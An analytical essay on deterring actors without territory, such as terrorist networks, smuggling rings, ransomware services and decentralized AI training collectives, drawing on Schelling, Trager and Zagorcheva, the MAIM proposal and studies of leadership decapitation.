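# Deterring actors without fixed territory: terrorist groups, illicit networks and decentralized AI developers

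## What does deterrence need, and what is missing when there is no territory?

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade an actor not to do something by shaping what it expects to gain and lose. In the 1770s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham supposed that criminals weigh the likely punishment against the profit of the crime, and Cold War strategists later applied much the same reasoning to states. They usually proposed to threaten something that stays in place. The Soviet Union, for example, had cities and an army that its government wanted to keep.

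A terrorist network, or a group of programmers who know one another only online, may have no territory and no single facility whose loss would end its activity. Governments still have three broad ways to deter such a diffuse actor. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail or not worth the effort. Deterrence by delegitimization, a newer idea from research on terrorism, weakens the beliefs and approval that make the act seem justified to the actor and its supporters.

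### Deterring, compelling and disrupting

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he separated deterrence from what he called compellence, the attempt to make an adversary do something. They differ mostly in timing and in who has to move. A deterrer lays a minefield, for example, and waits, ideally forever. A compeller has to start something painful and keep it going until the other side complies, so it needs a deadline and the ability to stop.

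Bowen (2002) points out in *Deterring Mass-Casualty Terrorism* that the American air strikes on Libya in 1986 were partly compellence, because Muammar Gaddafi was already sponsoring attacks on American targets in Europe and Washington wanted him to stop. He also classes as compellence the demand after September 11, 2001 that the Taliban hand over al Qaeda members. The demand failed, and an American-led coalition removed the regime by force. In his account, deterrence applied only to other governments that had not yet sheltered terrorists but might consider it.

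Diffuse actors tend to fall on the harder side of this distinction. Police often learn of a smuggling ring because it is already shipping goods, and Schelling noted that getting an opponent to abandon something under way has much of the awkwardness of compellence.

Disruption stops an actor physically or legally, whether or not the actor changes its mind. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling called this brute force and noted that it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, whereas a threat needs a victim with something to lose. Jail can disrupt or deter. A government that uses it to keep criminals off the streets measures success by how many it imprisons, while one that uses it to scare people away from crime does better the fewer it has to imprison.

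People who write about counterterrorism often confuse disrupting a group with deterring it. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, a paper for a US military study, argues that defeating a group and deterring it are separate goals, and imagines the same drone strike with two results. If the strike kills a group's bomb-maker, the group may simply switch to shooting attacks. If it kills a leader who held out for violence, the survivors may start to consider another strategy. Killing a commander or seizing a server is therefore good evidence of disruption but, taken alone, not of deterrence. Evidence for deterrence is always weaker because only its failures are visible. When an attack does not happen, nobody can show whether the threat was decisive, marginal or irrelevant, a point Bowen makes about mass-casualty terrorism in particular.

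### What a threat needs

A threat works only on someone who can receive it. Schelling's example is a driver who bullies his way through an intersection. The other driver may give way if he sees the car coming, can control his own car and wants to avoid injury. Schelling remarked that the threat has no effect on a car with no driver.

The threatener also has to know what the target values, and has to seem both able and willing to take it away. A state may be able to carry out a threat without seeming willing to. After 2001 some writers proposed threatening the families and supporters of terrorist leaders. Bowen doubted that an elected government could do so openly, given its legal and ethical constraints, and thought the target would probably disbelieve a secret threat too, because it would know about those constraints.

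Deterrence also needs assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the person who stops is safe. Schelling describes threatening to get angry at one of his children, but the threat failed when another child pointed out that he was already angry. For the same reason, a threat needs some room for a bargain. If one side's only aim is something the other cannot tolerate, neither has anything to offer, and only force remains.

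Criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, which works on the person punished, from general deterrence, which works on onlookers. (Strategists use "general deterrence" differently, to mean a standing threat in quiet times.) Schelling had both audiences in mind when he wrote that a costly defence can discourage a repeat by the same opponent "or anyone else". With diffuse actors, the onlookers often matter more, and killing a militant can deter only others who hear of it. Sin thinks a strike can send a strong message to groups considering terrorism, but that the message is stronger if governments reserve strikes for groups that use violence and visibly reward those that do not, which gives onlookers assurance as well as a threat.

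### A rule for when an actor tries

These pieces fit into a simple rule. An actor tries when

sV − pC − K > 0

where s is the chance of success, V the value of success, p the chance of punishment, C the size of the penalty and K the cost of trying. All five are the actor's own estimates. A government can double its real chance of catching someone and change nothing if that person does not notice.

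Suppose V = 10, s = 0.5, p = 0.1, C = 20 and K = 1. These invented numbers show how each kind of deterrence enters the calculation.

| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 2 − 1 | +2: the actor tries |
| Denial halves s to 0.25 | 2.5 − 2 − 1 | −0.5: it does not |
| Punishment becomes twice as likely, p = 0.2 | 5 − 4 − 1 | 0: it has no reason to try |
| Delegitimization halves V to 5 | 2.5 − 2 − 1 | −0.5: it does not |

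Punishment works through p and C. Denial works mainly through s, and it also raises K when better defences force an attacker to spend more. Delegitimization works mainly by lowering V, because many groups value success largely for the approval it brings. It can also raise K if recruits and donors drift away. Disruption is not in the formula because it removes the option to act without changing what the actor wants. However, an actor that expects disruption will lower its estimate of s, so a good record of breaking up plots can deter indirectly.

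If deterrence is calculated as the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment, doubling either has the same effect, but people seem to respond to the two differently. Sin cites a 2023 paper by Wolfowicz and colleagues, which found that more arrests and convictions deter terrorism but longer sentences do not.

The bigger problem in deterring diffuse actors is a small p. If an anonymous actor puts its chance of punishment at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the result is 5 − 0.2 − 1 = +3.8, and doubling p lowers it only to +3.6. To deter this actor through the penalty alone, C would have to rise from 20 to 400. Anonymity makes punishment nearly useless as a deterrent, while halving s still lowers the result by 2.5, as before.

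Assurance adds one more term, q, the chance that an actor suffers the penalty even if it holds back. Holding back is then worth −qC, and the actor tries when sV − (p − q)C − K is above zero. If q equals p, as it might when a government hunts a group's members whatever they do, the penalty drops out and the result is +4, twice the original figure. Punishing more people indiscriminately can therefore make the act more attractive than it was.

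The rule also covers only one option at a time, and actors usually have several. Suppose a second target is worth 8 with a 0.4 chance of success, at the same risk and cost. It yields 3.2 − 2 − 1 = +0.2, so the actor ignores it while the original target yields +2. Once guards reduce the original target's yield to −0.5, the second target becomes the best option. Bowen calls this the balloon effect, and he worries that the substitute may be less predictable and more dangerous than the attack that denial prevented.

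### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to apply deterrence to artificial intelligence passes most of these tests because it is about buildings. Readers need four terms to follow it. Training means adjusting an AI model's numerical parameters, called weights, on large amounts of data until the model performs well. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, supplied mostly by specialized chips. A model has open weights if its developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. A model hub is a website, such as Hugging Face, that stores models and distributes them to the public.

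In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power will tolerate a rival building an AI far beyond human ability, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states will therefore sabotage the project, and since each side can foresee this, each should hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. The threat escalates from espionage to covert tampering with a training run, then open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities.

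In theory, all four requirements are met. The threat is addressed to a government, which values its AI project and has other assets that a rival could also threaten. The rival's ability to do damage depends on the target being large and visible. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers, that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction. For assurance, they recommend inspections and other transparency measures, so that states can identify dangerous projects and leave alone data centers that only serve consumers.

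Critics doubt that this holds even between states. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so nobody knows at what point a rival should strike. They add that a government can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere, and that decentralized training, which spreads the work over computers contributed by many independent parties, leaves fewer sites worth hitting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack, only the threat of ballistic strikes remains, and relying on it is dangerously unstable. These objections have some force against MAIM between the United States and China. They nearly rule it out against a collective with no site of its own, because even a ballistic strike would have no target.

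Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM requires rational actors and constrains the intentions of superpowers. For "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose limiting capabilities instead, chiefly by controlling AI chips and model weights. Volunteers who train a model together over the internet fit neither category, since they are not a superpower and most of them are not terrorists.

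Value is the requirement that holds up best when the actor is diffuse. Sin lists what violent groups prize in place of territory, including popularity, religious or political legitimacy, prestige, cohesion, leaders and a safe haven, and most of these can be put under pressure, though seldom by bombing. The addressee may be missing, or there may be hundreds, none able to answer for the rest. Ability suffers because anonymity and distance lower p. Assurance is probably the weakest of the four requirements. A government that has promised to destroy a group cannot easily promise to spare a member who quits, and in a loose collective a person who stops may still be punished for what the others go on doing.

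### Five kinds of actor without territory

The missing conditions for deterrence vary by actor. Of these actors, a militant group such as al Qaeda is the most like a state. It has leaders who can receive a threat, supporters whose opinion it needs, and often a host government that others can pressure. But it may not fear the usual penalty, since some members expect to die.

People in a smuggling network have plenty to lose. The ring around A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology abroad, depended on businessmen with companies and bank accounts in ordinary countries. But a government had to identify these men before it could threaten them.

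In a criminal service such as ransomware, a core team rents out software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and its customers carry out the attacks. The team has money and a reputation among those customers to lose, but it often works from a country whose police leave it alone.

Some developers write software that keeps running without them. The standard example is Tornado Cash, which mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. Prosecutors can threaten the developers in the ordinary way, but punishing them does not stop the program. Like Schelling's car with no driver, the program cannot respond to a threat.

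An AI training collective pools the computers of many contributors to train one model. It usually has a coordinator (the person, firm or server that admits participants and keeps the run going), which a government can threaten. Contributors may work under their own names and break no law, which makes them easy to find but awkward to punish. If the collective publishes the weights on a model hub and strangers copy them, threatening the coordinator or the contributors cannot bring those copies back, so a government that wants to deter the release has to act before the upload.

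## Why did theorists decide after 2001 that terrorist networks can be deterred?

In September 2002, a year after al Qaeda's attacks, President George W. Bush sent Congress a new National Security Strategy. The strategy "essentially abandons concepts of deterrence" and prefers to strike first, according to a summary, *Bush Sends New National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002). In an extract published in The Irish Times as *We cannot let our enemies strike first*, the administration argued that the Soviet Union had been cautious and had treated weapons of mass destruction as a last resort, but that the new enemies saw them as weapons of choice, and so "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy."

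Many experts thought the same. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, recalled how quickly academics and policymakers dismissed deterrence after the attacks. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study for a Pentagon research agency, called the concept "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. A few writers disagreed early. In December 2001 an Israeli research institute, the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, published *Rediscovering Deterrence after September 11, 2001*, which argued that threatening retaliation was often the only realistic answer to deep hatred. Morgan (2002), in *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East*, distinguished between types of terrorist and argued that governments could deter some of them.

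The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva gave a much fuller reply in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006). They found that the case against deterrence rested on three claims: that terrorists are irrational, that many of them are willing to die, and that they have no "return address" for a government to retaliate against. They answered by asking which of the people behind an attack a government could sway, at what stage, and away from which acts, rather than by proposing to deter a hijacker already in the cockpit.

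### Rational enough

Deterrence requires much less than full rationality, a point Trager and Zagorcheva take from the political scientist Robert Jervis. They therefore need to show only that terrorist groups give some weight to costs and benefits. These groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them, even if some of their members do not. They also make deals with people whose beliefs they reject. In 2001, Colombian police arrested three members of the Irish Republican Army on suspicion of teaching urban bombing to the FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army. Trager and Zagorcheva doubt that the Irishmen had adopted Colombian Marxism and infer that the two groups had made a trade.

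Davis and Jenkins agree that terrorists are not irrational, but add that some live in a closed world and tolerate sharp conflicts between their beliefs and obvious facts. This probably matters more than any failure of reasoning. The quantities in the previous section's rule are the actor's own estimates, so an isolated group may weigh them sensibly but greatly underestimate p, the chance of punishment.

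### People with something to lose

The Pentagon agency had asked Davis and Jenkins what al Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could threaten it. They concluded that threatening al Qaeda as a whole was the wrong approach, because it was a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, logisticians, recruiters, foot soldiers, religious figures and sympathetic communities. A committed leader may be impossible to persuade, but a rich donor who lives comfortably while he pays for other people's violence probably is not. Davis and Jenkins saw no single part whose destruction would bring down the rest, so they recommended putting pressure on many parts at once, without knowing beforehand which would yield.

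The table below draws on both studies.

| Role | What this person or government can lose | Possible pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Control of the group, a reputation for winning | Make attacks likely to fail |
| Financier | Wealth, freedom, social standing | Trace the money after an attack and prosecute |
| Host government | Its security, perhaps its hold on power | Threaten force or withhold aid |
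| Foot soldier | The success that would give his death a point | Guard the target |
| Recruiter or religious figure | Standing among believers | Encourage open debate with rival clerics |

Trager and Zagorcheva particularly emphasize financiers, because investigators have a reasonable chance of finding them and they have assets. They admit that nobody can trace every donor in advance. But after a large attack, a government can concentrate its investigators on the money behind it, and a record of doing so may deter other donors.

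Punishing one group may deter others, which gives a government a reason to go to greater lengths to punish than the individual case seems to deserve. Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, and Italy released the leader of the group responsible. Trager and Zagorcheva blame Washington, which was unwilling to accept the diplomatic consequences of pressing the Italians. Those consequences may well have been too serious to accept for the sake of one prisoner, but accepting them looks more reasonable if other militants were watching.

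A smaller threat can also be enough early in a plot. The September 11 attacks took years of recruiting, fund-raising, visa applications and flight lessons, and at each stage the participants could have judged the risk too great. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to everyone involved (again an invented number). A man about to board the plane may put the chance of success at 0.8, so only an expected penalty above 8 would stop him. A donor whom recruiters approach two years earlier may put it at 0.1, so an expected penalty just above 1 is enough. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that early preparations are often the hardest to detect, but they reply that neither the penalty nor the chance of detection has to be as high. They do not discuss one drawback. Early preparations often look innocent, so a government that punishes them will sometimes punish innocent people, which weakens the assurance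 that holding back is safe.

In *Toward an Analytic Basis for Influence Strategy in Counterterrorism*, Davis (2012) later modeled how groups and individuals make decisions, to find which parts of a terrorist network are easiest to influence.

### Threatening the cause

Threatening to kill people who accept death does little to deter them, so Trager and Zagorcheva propose threatening the political goals they would die for. They sort groups by how strongly members value their political goals over everything else, and by whether the deterring state could accept any of those goals.

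| | The state could accept some of the group's goals | The state could accept none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Members value life, money or standing enough to hesitate | Threaten life, money or standing | Threaten life, money or standing |
| Members will run any risk for the cause | Threaten the cause | No threat works for long |

They thought few groups belonged in the bottom right cell, and for the United States in 2006 they put only parts of al Qaeda there. Most of the 42 foreign groups then on the State Department's terrorism list cared mainly about a conflict at home in which the United States had little stake. Such a group might gain something by helping al Qaeda, but it would lose much more if the United States responded by strongly backing the group's local enemy.

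Fervor does not weaken a threat to a group's political cause, because it also makes the group value that cause more. Suppose a separatist group expects to gain 2 by sheltering al Qaeda's trainers, but doing so brings a one in ten chance of ruining a local cause worth 30 to it. The expected result is 2 − 3 = −1, so the group refuses. If its members were ten times as fervent about politics of every kind, the result would be 20 − 30 = −10, and they would refuse more firmly. If the penalty were instead prison, which fervor does not make any worse, the expected cost would stay at 3. The result would then be 20 − 3 = 17, and the group would shelter the trainers.

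The same idea answers much of the "return address" objection. Many groups have known base areas, and governments find members of the others when they make it a priority. A government can also set back a group's cause without finding anyone, by arming the state the group is fighting, helping the group's rivals, pressing other governments to make no concessions, or blocking travel and fund-raising.

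The argument holds only under fairly strict conditions. There has to be room for a bargain. The state must be strong enough to threaten the group with harm, but a state that could easily destroy the group would have little reason to bargain. The state also has to offer something it can take back, such as staying out of a local war. Releasing captured militants does not meet this condition, because a state cannot easily reverse it and a highly motivated group does not fear capture.

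A state also cannot pursue every group at once, and groups that know this will take its threats less seriously. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that the state announce it will use most of its resources against whichever group proves the most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, and no good reason to trust them if they propose to act together.

### Two groups in the southern Philippines

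Trager and Zagorcheva tested the argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. A group that holds back may never have wanted to attack, but the MILF was a useful test because it had already worked with al Qaeda and with Jemaah Islamiah, the Southeast Asian network behind the Bali bombing of 2002. Western and Asian intelligence sources reported that it had opened its main base, Camp Abubakar, to foreign fighters at Osama bin Laden's request. Pressure on the MILF also rose suddenly after September 2001, for reasons that had little to do with the group.

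The MILF kept fighting after Philippine troops overran Camp Abubakar in 2000, so force could hurt the group but not end it. After September 11, Washington and Manila threatened to place it on the American terrorism list. The American ambassador warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid if the group did not cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah. The group also had something to gain, since Manila was willing to negotiate over many of its demands and the United States had little objection to them.

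In November 2002 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) promised to help arrest about 100 suspected al Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah operatives. It warned Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group funded largely by ransom, to stay out of its territory. The MILF later gave the Philippine army intelligence and operational support against kidnappers, including information on its own former members.

Meanwhile, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation against Abu Sayyaf from January to July 2002. They killed several hundred members and pacified the group's stronghold on the island of Basilan. But most of its leaders survived, the group moved to the island of Jolo, and the bombings resumed. Two of the three hostages the troops had hoped to free died. Trager and Zagorcheva treat the operation as a rough guide to what each side could have expected from a war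 over the MILF.

This is probably the best case in the literature, but it is weaker than it looks. The ambassador's warning about aid came in October 2003, eleven months after the MILF's promise, so Washington apparently still believed that the ties existed. Helping the army against kidnappers, whom the MILF had already condemned, may also have been a small concession. Trager and Zagorcheva say that they can only speculate about whether the threats moved the peace talks, which had begun years earlier. The MILF did sign a peace agreement with Manila in 2014. Most important for diffuse actors, the MILF had camps, a population and a homeland it hoped to govern, so it was much easier to threaten than a network scattered across several countries.

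### Making attacks pointless

Deterrence by denial does not depend on knowing where a group is located. Trager and Zagorcheva think it works to some degree against every kind of group, including those that threats of punishment cannot deter. It also helps the other methods, because a group that expects to gain less from violence is easier to persuade to give it up.

Later writers broadened both older forms of deterrence, punishment and denial. According to Sin, they extended punishment from states to organizations and individuals, which is how targeted killing entered the debate. They also divided denial into several parts. One is protecting targets with guards and barriers. Another is behavioral denial, which prevents particular actions, for example through unpredictable police checks, because planners dislike surprises. A third is mitigation, which limits the damage from a successful attack.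 Mitigation lowers V rather than s in the rule, because the attackers get less of what they wanted.

The record of deterring terrorists by guarding targets is mixed. Al Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, partly because better-guarded targets elsewhere were harder to hit. Skeptics take this as proof that guarding one place only moves the attack. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the guards still helped, because without them al Qaeda would have struck something it valued more. Airliners are a harder case for the theory. Al Qaeda or its affiliates plotted against them in 2006, 2009 and 2010, after governments had spent heavily to protect them. Even a foiled plot against an airliner makes headlines around the world, so if publicity is part of the reward, better screening removes only some of it.

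### Pressing the host state

In triadic deterrence, a government threatens a third party that has influence over the group, usually the state that shelters or pays it, and leaves that third party to restrain the group. Sin traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Robert Harkavy and illustrates it with Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran supports. The United States might tell Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for anything Hezbollah does to American interests.

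Turkey used this method on Syria in 1998. The Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, was fighting Turkey while its leader, Abdullah Öcalan, lived under Syrian protection. Turkey moved troops to the border and threatened to invade. Syria expelled Öcalan, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya the following year. The threat could work because Syria had territory, an army and a government that wanted to survive. Syria also valued the PKK mainly as a way to harass Turkey, so it had little reason to risk a war over the group.

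Whether threatening a host state can restrain a terrorist group depends on how much the group needs its host, how much the host values the group, and whether the host can control it. In 2001 the Taliban valued al Qaeda too much and had too little control over it for threats to work. They had come to rely on al Qaeda almost as much as it relied on them, and they would not give it up even to avoid invasion. A weak government may be willing to restrain a group but unable to do so. Trager and Zagorcheva add that threats work better against support for large attacks than for small ones, which sponsors may get away with because a powerful state's response will probably match the scale of the attack.

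Davis and Jenkins wanted to push the method much further for weapons of mass destruction. They suggested that the United States announce that it would turn its full force on any state or organization that even tolerated terrorists acquiring such weapons within its borders, and that it would lower its standards of evidence in assigning guilt. This might well make governments more vigilant, but it would also weaken assurance, because Washington might punish a government for something that government did not know about.

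### What Israel's record shows

Israeli officers developed a different theory during their country's long fight against armed groups. Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, set it out in *Cumulative Deterrence and the War on Terrorism* (2004), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. Cumulative deterrence treats each attack as one round in a long contest, whereas in ordinary nuclear deterrence a single attack counts as a failure. In Sin's summary, the state wins campaign after campaign, and the opponent learns from each defeat to expect less from violence.

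In the opening example of the previous section, an actor with a 0.5 chance of success had a reason to try. If V, p, C and K stay the same, the actor stops trying once repeated defeats lower its own estimate of that chance, s, to 0.3. But defeats can also raise V by bringing recruits and a desire for revenge, and they may teach the actor to fight better.

Hezbollah is the most instructive case. In 1996 Israel launched Operation Grapes of Wrath, which one of its generals said would "break Hezbollah". About 400,000 Lebanese fled north, and Israeli fire killed 102 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound. Hezbollah fired hundreds of rockets into northern Israel throughout the operation. The refugees put pressure on the Lebanese government, which pushed Hezbollah to make concessions. The operation ended with an American-brokered agreement in which Hezbollah promised not to attack targets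 inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah went on fighting Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon.

Trager and Zagorcheva wrote that this agreement had generally held "to the present day". In July 2006, a few months after their article appeared, Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and a 34-day war followed. In August its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. The border then stayed mostly quiet, including while Israel fought Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, in 2008 and 2009. On October 7, 2023, Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, after Israeli leaders had come to believe that they had deterred it. Hezbollah opened fire the next day.

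So Israel was able to limit where and how Hezbollah fought, for years at a time. The first lull lasted about ten years and the second about seventeen, which fits the theory of cumulative deterrence, although two intervals are too few to establish a trend. Israel's record does not show that such groups gave up violence. It also suggests that a long lull can be dangerous, since Hezbollah used the second to build a much larger arsenal. Trager and Zagorcheva had described this risk as "temporary deterrence". A group that cannot be bought off may wait, build its strength and strike harder, while the state grows complacent. Sin also lists an unpublished critique of the doctrine by two sociologists, based on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 1987 to 2007.

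### Deterred, weakened or waiting?

A group that stops attacking may be afraid, too weak, or saving its strength. Some kinds of evidence can still tell fear from weakness.

| Evidence | If the group is afraid | If the group is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the threat does not cover | They continue | They fall too |
| Weapons, money and recruits | They hold steady or grow | They shrink |
| Timing of the change | It follows a credible threat | It follows raids and arrests |
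| Private messages between leaders | They argue about consequences | They complain of shortages |

Hezbollah after 1996 does well on the first of these tests. It kept attacking soldiers in Lebanon but mostly left towns in Israel alone, so it had the means to attack and chose where to use them. Nasrallah's remark belongs in the last row, although he made it in public and had reasons to please a Lebanese audience that had just lived through a war.

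The fall in Palestinian suicide bombings during the uprising of 2000 to 2005 is much harder to interpret. Israel built a barrier, put guards at cafés and bus stations, arrested militants and killed many of their leaders, all within a few years. Any of these measures could have made bombings fail, made planners give up, or removed the planners. Some wanted men were deterred, in that they turned themselves in to avoid being killed, but this is very little evidence that deterrence explains the fall across the uprising as a whole.

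Waiting is the hardest to detect, because a patient group and a frightened one can look alike in all four rows. Both keep their weapons and discuss the consequences of an attack. Growing stocks of weapons are a warning sign, but a frightened group may also arm itself for defense. Often only another attack shows that the group was waiting.

### Has the word been stretched too far?

Davis and Jenkins came to prefer the word "influence". Their measures range from co-opting opponents, through persuasion and threats, to "deter next time by crushing now". If all of these count as deterrence, so does nearly everything a government does about terrorism, and any drop in attacks will seem to confirm the theory. This is a serious objection, because a government cannot use a theory that explains every success to choose between bribing opponents and bombing them.

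Defenders of the broad usage reply that nuclear retaliation was always only one way of changing what an opponent expects to gain and lose. That is fair, but it does not say where the concept ends. Trager and Zagorcheva's definition does. It requires a threat or action that raises the opponent's perceived costs and an offer of something better if the opponent refrains. The deterrer must itself impose those costs in at least some circumstances. This excludes economic aid and attempts to win people over with arguments. It also seems to exclude most of delegitimization, since a cleric who condemns a bombing of his own accord is not carrying out any government's threat.

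Sin, who reviewed about twenty years of this work in a 2024 paper, keeps the wide range of tools but asks for more precision in using them. Sin argues that a government should first decide whether it wants to deter terrorism as a tactic, meaning a certain kind of attack on a certain kind of target, or as a strategy, meaning the group's reliance on violence. A retaliatory strike might be enough to deter the tactic, but deterring the strategy requires a visible and better alternative to violence, with force in a minor role. Sin also notes that a group might give up terrorism and attack soldiers instead, which a government may not regard as much of a success. Even in the middle of a war, Sin argues, a state can deter a group from one act, such as acquiring chemical weapons, while trying to defeat the group, but only if the state has a harsher punishment in reserve.

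Sin writes that the existing literature refutes the critics but cites no particular study, and most of the work under review is conceptual. Among the newer papers Sin lists, those closest to tests rely on criminology. They include a study of arrests and sentences by Wolfowicz and colleagues and a paper by Stein and Levi that uses experimental results to examine deterrence by denial. Neither deals with host states or decades of repeated defeats. The evidence for triadic and cumulative deterrence is still mostly a handful of case histories, and in nearly all of them the actor under pressure had territory to lose.

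## Does removing leaders weaken a network?

Leadership removal, which researchers usually call decapitation, means killing, capturing or arresting the head of a group. Researchers have measured its results far more systematically than those of threats to host states or repeated defeats, but they still disagree about whether it works.

*When Heads Roll* (2009), by the political scientist Jenna Jordan, was the most comprehensive study of leader removal up to then. It found that removal rarely destroys a terrorist group and can even help it survive, as Jordan later summarized in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* Two articles in the same 2012 issue of the journal *International Security* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price 2012) studied terrorist groups, and *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) studied insurgencies.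 Jordan's 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, used a larger dataset than her first study and again found removal ineffective overall.

| Study | Cases | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 article | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Groups that never lost a leader | 53% of groups that lost a leader collapsed, against 70% of the others |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that had not lost a leader | Groups that had lost one were 3.6 to 6.7 times likelier to end |
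| Johnston | 118 attempts in 90 insurgencies, 1975–2003 | Attempts that failed | Success raised the chance that the war ended that year by 27 percentage points, and of a government victory by 32 |
| Jordan's book | 1,276 incidents, 1970–2016 | Groups that had not lost a leader | No significant effect on survival |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In a 2009 study, Jordan counted a removal as successful only if the group was then inactive for two years, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Price thinks this standard is too strict, and compares it to rejecting chemotherapy because patients feel worse at first. In his data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, but about 70 percent had ended by 2008.

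Jordan (2012), reviewing both articles in *Article Review 15*, replied that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it. The objection is fair, but Price had partly answered it by also running versions of his model in which a removal could have an effect only in the same year, or only in the first two years. In those versions, groups that had lost a leader were still more likely to end.

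The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Price estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that a group ends in a given year if it has lasted that long. His model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is the baseline rate at time t, x records whether the group has lost its leader (along with facts such as its size, ideology and allies), and β measures how much each of these matters. Suppose a group has a 5 percent chance of ending this year. Price's results would raise that to roughly 18 to 34 percent if it lost its leader.

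Jordan's collapse rates, 53 percent for groups that lost leaders and 70 percent for groups that did not, compare groups over their whole lives. This may tilt the result against removal, because groups that last longer give a government more time to find their leaders. In a hypothetical set of ten groups, five fall apart in their first year, before the police have identified anyone. The police catch the leaders of the other five in year ten, and three of those groups then collapse. The collapse rate is 100 percent for groups that kept their leaders and 60 percent for groups that lost them, even if the arrests caused all three later collapses.

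Cause and effect remain hard to separate because governments do not choose their targets at random. They may find it easier to catch leaders of groups that are already failing, or they may try hardest when a group is winning. Price therefore looked at leaders who died of illness or accident. Their groups were 2.5 times more likely to end than groups that had not lost a leader in this way, which suggests that the loss itself damages a group. But the estimate is based on very few cases and is only marginally significant.

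Johnston used a better method, comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Attempts often fail by bad luck. In 1916 an American team got into the camp of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa and poisoned his coffee, but he drank only about half of it and became slightly ill. If luck largely decides the outcome, the groups whose leaders escaped show what would have happened to the others if their leaders had escaped too. Only 46 of Johnston's 118 attempts succeeded. He compared the backgrounds of successes and failures, including the type of government, wealth and terrain, and the only notable difference was that successes tended to come in more populous countries. An insurgency ended in only about 9 percent of the years in his data, so a gain of 27 points is large.

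Jordan objects that this design compares successful attempts with failed ones, whereas a government also needs to compare successful attempts with leaving the group alone. If failed attempts kill civilians and bring in recruits, successful ones will look more effective than they are. Johnston had tested for this by matching years with attempts to similar years without any, and failed attempts seemed to make little difference either way. I would still not rely too heavily on his result, because his data stop in 2003, before most American drone strikes, and his cases are guerrilla wars rather than networks scattered across several countries.

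Ending a group is also different from making it less violent. Johnston found fewer attacks and deaths after successful attempts, but only once he controlled for the region and the method used. Abrahms and Mierau (2017), in *Leadership Matters*, found that government killings of leaders tend to make a group's violence more indiscriminate, most likely because lower-ranking members with fewer scruples about attacking civilians gain influence.

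*Explaining Terrorism* (2015) describes how junior members of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, were freer to attack civilians once its leaders came under pressure. The political scientist Anouk Rigterink raises a similar possibility about drone strikes, according to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*. Targeting a group's leaders may therefore end the group sooner but make it more dangerous to civilians until then.

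### What helps a group outlive its leader

Young groups are usually the most vulnerable to losing a leader. In Price's model, the loss multiplies a group's chance of ending by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is roughly the group's age in years. The multiplier is about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty, when Price thinks there may be no real effect. Jordan also found that groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse, and that those over forty always survived. Johnston, however, found a larger effect in wars that had lasted more than ten years, perhaps because long campaigns wear down morale. Jordan suspects that Johnston's result would change if he divided the older groups more finely.

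Age probably matters because older groups are better organized. Jordan argues that they tend to acquire staff, rules and a clear order of succession. Price thinks most terrorist groups find it difficult to build such a structure. Written procedures help the police, and a well-trained deputy may stage a coup. Abimael Guzmán, who led Peru's Shining Path, had prepared nobody to replace him, and his capture in 1992 crippled the group. Jordan points out that al Qaeda in Iraq did develop a bureaucracy despite these risks.

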